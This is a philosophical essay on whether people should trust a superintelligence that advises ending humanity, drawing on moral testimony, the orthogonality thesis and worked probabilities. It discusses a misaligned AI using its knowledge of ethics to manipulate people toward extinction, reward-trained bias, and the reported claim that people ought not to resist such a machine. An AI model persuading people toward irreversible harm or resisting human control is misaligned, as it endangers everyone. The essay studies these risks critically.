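A critic needs to refute only one premise. If the human premise is false, for instance, the argument fails whatever we think about people who never exist.

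However, an argument can fail and still have a true conclusion. For example, the argument "all fish live in the sea, and whales are fish, so whales live in the sea" has two false premises but a true conclusion. Similarly, the argument from human benefit gives the wrong reason for rejecting extinction, but extinction might still not be good.

A critic who wants to show that extinction *would* be good must therefore also show that the gains would outweigh what people would lose, and that no less drastic change would be better still. Even then, the critic would have shown only that extinction is the better outcome, not that anyone would be permitted to cause it.

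## How much a superintelligence's recommendation would prove

A superintelligence that recommended ending humanity would presumably give its reasons, and its authority would matter only where people couldn't judge those reasons for themselves. A reader who can follow every step of a proof learns little more from hearing that a famous mathematician wrote it, but if the proof is ten thousand pages long, she has to trust the mathematician. People would have to trust a superintelligence in the same way if its recommendation rested on a comparison of billions of possible lives.

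### Taking a moral conclusion on someone's word

Suppose a friend tells you that eating meat is wrong and doesn't say why. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls this "pure moral testimony". Most people would take the friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but would find it odd to adopt her view about whether to eat them just because she said so.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath gives a similar example in an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *Sarah McGrath*. A man has thought about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but he is a vegetarian because his wife told him eating meat is immoral. This seems strange, though nobody would find it strange if he turned left at a junction because she has a better sense of direction. McGrath nevertheless thinks that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring to others. If moral questions have correct answers, some people are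 probably better than others at finding them. Her paper *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) treats doubts about moral experts as a formidable problem for moral realists.

People may be suspicious of moral deference just because they are reluctant to defer to someone who is no better placed to judge than they are. If two people look out of the same window, it would be strange for one to take the other's word about the weather. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers this explanation. If that explanation is right, people have no special reason to ignore an adviser they know to be much better at ethics, but they need a way of knowing that it is.

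Hills thinks that even a reliable adviser usually can't give people moral understanding just by telling them the answer. A person with moral understanding can explain in her own words why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. Hills describes a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because someone told him to. He does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. The same would be true of a last generation that stayed childless only because a machine told it to, even if staying childless were right.

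*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) objects that this may show only that relying on testimony is less than ideal, not that it is bad. Hills herself accepts that some people should rely on it. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and would do better to believe the women who point it out. Trusting a reliable person can also be a first step towards seeing things for oneself. If people trusted the adviser about extinction, humanity would have little time left for the later steps.

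### How anyone could check a moral expert

People can find out whether a weather app is reliable by going outside, and whether a cobbler is good by wearing the shoes. McGrath doubts that ethics offers any check as independent as these. Singer and Korsgaard have very different moral theories, and people have to decide which of them is more reliable using the same moral judgement they were hoping to improve. Pierson and Gibert point out that someone with terrible moral judgement will tend to pick advisers who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still identify a good navigator.

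McGrath thinks this makes moral experts hard but not impossible to identify. For instance, if moral theorists who now disagree all came to the same view, that would be some evidence that they had found the answer. Hills adds that the expert only needs to be right about the question at hand, not about every moral question.

Testing a superintelligence on moral questions that people have already settled, such as whether slavery was wrong, would not establish that it is right about extinction. A total utilitarian, a negative utilitarian and a defender of rights could all pass that test, yet they disagree about whether extinction would be good.

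The adviser's factual claims are easier to check than its moral ones. If it predicts how many people will have chronic pain in five years, people can wait and count. A good record would justify some trust in its forecasts of how future lives will go. McGrath makes a similar point about a history professor who tells students which Nazi was the worst. They can reasonably believe him because he knows what each Nazi did, even if they don't think his moral judgement is better than theirs. But accurate forecasts wouldn't show that the adviser weighs suffering against happiness correctly.

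### Whether intelligence brings good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that a machine better than people at everything else must also be better at ethics. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, so a superintelligence could have the single goal of making paperclips.

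Critics of the thesis expect better reasoners to find better goals. Müller and Cannon argue that if people can ask whether their goals are worth having, a superintelligence can too. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to the rest of the world may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support.

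Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* traces the disagreement to Hume and Kant. Humeans think that learning about the world can show people how to satisfy their desires but shouldn't change what they ultimately want. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, and that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more.

Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar. A Kantian will say that a fully rational person would see that this indifference makes no sense. A Humean can answer that the man might plan brilliantly and have perfectly consistent desires, so more intelligence wouldn't necessarily remove the indifference.

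In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the orthogonality thesis by separating moral knowledge from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in history and not care about doing what they recommend. If it wants only paperclips, it has no reason to change its goal, because doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares such a superintelligence to a footballer who wants his team to win. Losing that goal would make a win less likely, since he might join the other side.

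People sometimes change their most basic goals, which looks like a counterexample. Dung answers that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drive for food or oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. He also thinks machines may differ from people in this respect.

Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" is the view that a superintelligence would learn the moral truth and act on it, which seems to threaten this defence. Dung grants for the sake of argument that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. But he takes this to be a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the claim implies that the machine never made a sincere moral judgement, not that it will stop.

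Dung finds some support for the thesis in how engineers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers specify, and the method works for a wide range of rewards. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing properly. But Dung leaves open whether designers could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence no matter which reward they chose.

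He also reports a historical argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, because many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and had reasons to leave besides moral insight.

If Dung is right, the adviser could know the moral truth and still give bad advice. A machine that wanted people's land and electricity might use its understanding of ethics to write a persuasive case for extinction. If the Kantians are right, its advice deserves more weight, but that may not be reassuring, because Oxford University Press's essay suggests that superintelligences designed to be friendly might discover some higher purpose in which human beings don't matter. Dung writes that if extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist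 a moral superintelligence that caused it. A defender of the right not to be killed would disagree, and in any case people would need to know that extinction was good before they could act on Dung's claim.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people seem to reject the orthogonality thesis without having heard of it. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine pre-registered studies with nearly 4,000 participants. In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated Tom's or OmegaAI's intelligence as extremely high, and others that experts had rated it as very low. The rest read similar descriptions of Tom's or OmegaAI's morality. On a seven-point scale, participants who read about high intelligence rated Tom or OmegaAI as significantly more moral than those who read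 about low intelligence did.

These participants might have meant only that an intelligent agent knows more about morality. In later studies, the researchers therefore defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, and asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Competence included knowing people's moral norms and predicting when an act will have bad results, while motivation included wanting to help others and avoid harm.

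In one study, 362 people rated either a human named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased his or its intelligence. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for the human. In the final study, 365 people said directly how much they expected such a breakthrough to change each trait. The table gives the expected increases in standard deviations.

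| Trait | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The studies describe what people in Britain expect of imaginary machines, and those expectations could be wrong. Myers and Everett note that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If so, anyone who trusts an AI adviser because of its intelligence would be just as ready to trust an equally intelligent one that never had that training.

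### A worked probability

Suppose that before hearing the adviser, Mara thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that ending humanity is right. Suppose also that the adviser recommends it 90% of the time if it is right and 1% of the time if it isn't. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

Now imagine a million such situations. Ending humanity is right in 100 of them, and the adviser recommends it in 90 of those. It is wrong in the other 999,900, and the adviser recommends it in 9,999 of those. Only 90 of the 10,089 recommendations are correct, so the probability that ending humanity is right, once the adviser has recommended it, is:

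(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

The resulting probability that extinction is right is about 0.9%. The advice is strong evidence, because it raises the probability roughly ninetyfold, but it is still far more likely to be a false alarm. To raise the probability to one half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000, and to raise it to 99%, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1.1 million. An adviser that never missed a case in which extinction was right would raise the probability only to about 1%.

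The result also depends on how likely Mara thought it was that ending humanity was right before she heard the advice. If she thought the chance was 1 in 100, the same advice would raise it to about 48%. So people with different starting beliefs can reasonably respond very differently to the same recommendation.

A second opinion would help if it were independent. If two advisers with these error rates both recommended extinction, and their errors were unrelated, Mara's probability would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 45%. But two copies of the same system would probably make the same mistakes, and so might two systems trained on the same data.

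Metzinger stipulates in his thought experiment that the machine is reliable. A reader can accept this and ask what would follow, but the people in the story would have to find out whether it was true.

### Bias in people and bias in the adviser

A supporter of the advice can say that Mara's starting point is too low. If people have what Metzinger calls existence bias, they would feel sure that humanity should continue whether or not it should, so their feeling sure is poor evidence that it should.

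A critic could argue that the superintelligence's recommendation results from how it was trained. Suppose its designers rewarded it for reducing the number of people who report being in pain. No one would report pain in a world without people, so the superintelligence may have learned to argue for ending humanity whether or not that would be good.

Each explanation gives a reason to discount some evidence, but neither is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose Mara sets aside her intuition about extinction and raises her probability that it would be right from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the adviser's training makes it equally likely to recommend extinction whether this is right or wrong, its advice should leave her at 1 in 100.

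People can at least investigate the training. If engineers built several systems with different rewards and data, and all of them recommended extinction, a fault in one system's training would no longer explain the recommendation. The systems might still share an error from human writing or their designers' assumptions.

### The choices of the adviser's makers

In his reply to Metzinger, Gloor argues that what an "ethical" machine concludes depends on choices its makers have to make first. He doubts that there is only one correct way to teach a machine ethics. To give it ethical goals, its makers need to know exactly what they mean by "ethics", but they may have no exact meaning in mind, or may mean different things.

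They could let the machine learn from examples instead, but someone would have to choose and label the examples and decide what the machine should infer from them. If it treats whatever people choose as what they value, it will never conclude that they are biased. If it tries to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it will find many ways to resolve the conflicts within a person's values, and these may lead to different answers. Gloor concludes that people need to make a lot of philosophical progress themselves before a machine can help them with ethics.

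Metzinger's machine can therefore reach its conclusion only if its makers' instructions allow an answer that most people vehemently reject. Gloor thinks people might accept such instructions if the machine could eventually persuade them, by honest argument alone, that the answer fits what they care about on reflection. If it couldn't, they would have to choose between trusting the instructions and trusting their own belief that the outcome is unacceptable. Someone who trusted that belief could say that the machine had worked out one interpretation of what humans "should" value, based on its makers' judgement, rather than discovered what they do value.

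People would therefore have to decide in advance whether to rule out the answer that humanity should end. Gloor warns that if they never let a machine question the preference for continued existence, they might preserve a moral blind spot like those people have had before. But Gloor also warns that if there is no fixed moral truth to find, an inquiry without limits might end in supposed progress unrelated to what people now mean by ethics.

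Gloor does not say exactly where the limits should be. He favours a cooperative project that has the broadest possible support, leads to comparatively little suffering and includes safeguards against catastrophic failure. He thinks the need for broad support probably rules out universal anti-natalism, but not a future in which technology abolishes suffering.

If a machine is prevented from recommending human extinction, its advice that humanity should continue is no evidence that humanity should, because it would have given that advice anyway. It may be better to let the machine reach any conclusion but give it no power to end humanity.

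### Why being convinced is weak evidence

It is hard to tell whether a machine has persuaded people without trickery. A good barrister can sometimes win a weak case, and a superintelligence could be far more persuasive than any barrister. If it convinces people, that may be due more to its skill than to the truth of its conclusion.

Suppose a superintelligence could convince 95% of its listeners of a true moral conclusion and 90% of a false one. If Mara initially gave a conclusion a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, finding herself convinced should raise that only to about 1 in 9,500, even though she might feel certain.

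People's conviction would be better evidence that the argument is sound if they had checked it slowly and heard an equally capable system argue the other side. If the case for extinction still convinced them, the machine's skill at persuasion would be a less likely explanation.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

Someone who takes the advice seriously can still ask for time, because extinction can't be undone, and if continuing humanity proves to be a mistake, people can usually correct it later.

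A simple model shows how strong this reason can be. Let ending humanity now have a value of 0, and let p be the probability that the adviser is right. Suppose that fifty years of research would settle the question. If the adviser is wrong, humanity continues and its future is worth 1,000. If the adviser is right, humanity ends after the fifty years, and the additional suffering in that time is worth −10. The expected value of waiting is:

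(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 10

If p is 50%, this is 495, so waiting is much better than acting at once. Waiting remains better until p is above about 99%.

The objection is that delay will cause suffering if the advice is right. Around 130 million babies are born each year, so fifty years at that rate would add 6.5 billion lives. If most of those lives would be terrible, the value of waiting may be far lower than −10. If it is −500, waiting is worse than acting as soon as p is above two-thirds.

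Waiting is also useful only if people learn something in the meantime. If they would be just as uncertain in fifty years, the same argument could lead them to wait another fifty, and so on indefinitely. A supporter of the advice might reasonably suspect that those who want to wait never meant to consider it. They could answer this suspicion by saying beforehand what evidence would change their minds and how long they expect it to take to collect.

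Waiting could also become irreversible. If people settled many distant planets in the meantime, a later generation that agreed with the adviser might be unable to end humanity. The reason for waiting is therefore also a reason to postpone such steps while the question remains open.

How long people need to wait before acting on the recommendation depends on how humanity would end. If everyone stopped having children, people could change their minds for about forty years, while the last people born were still able to become parents. If the recommendation were to kill everyone, people would have to do all their checking before they acted.
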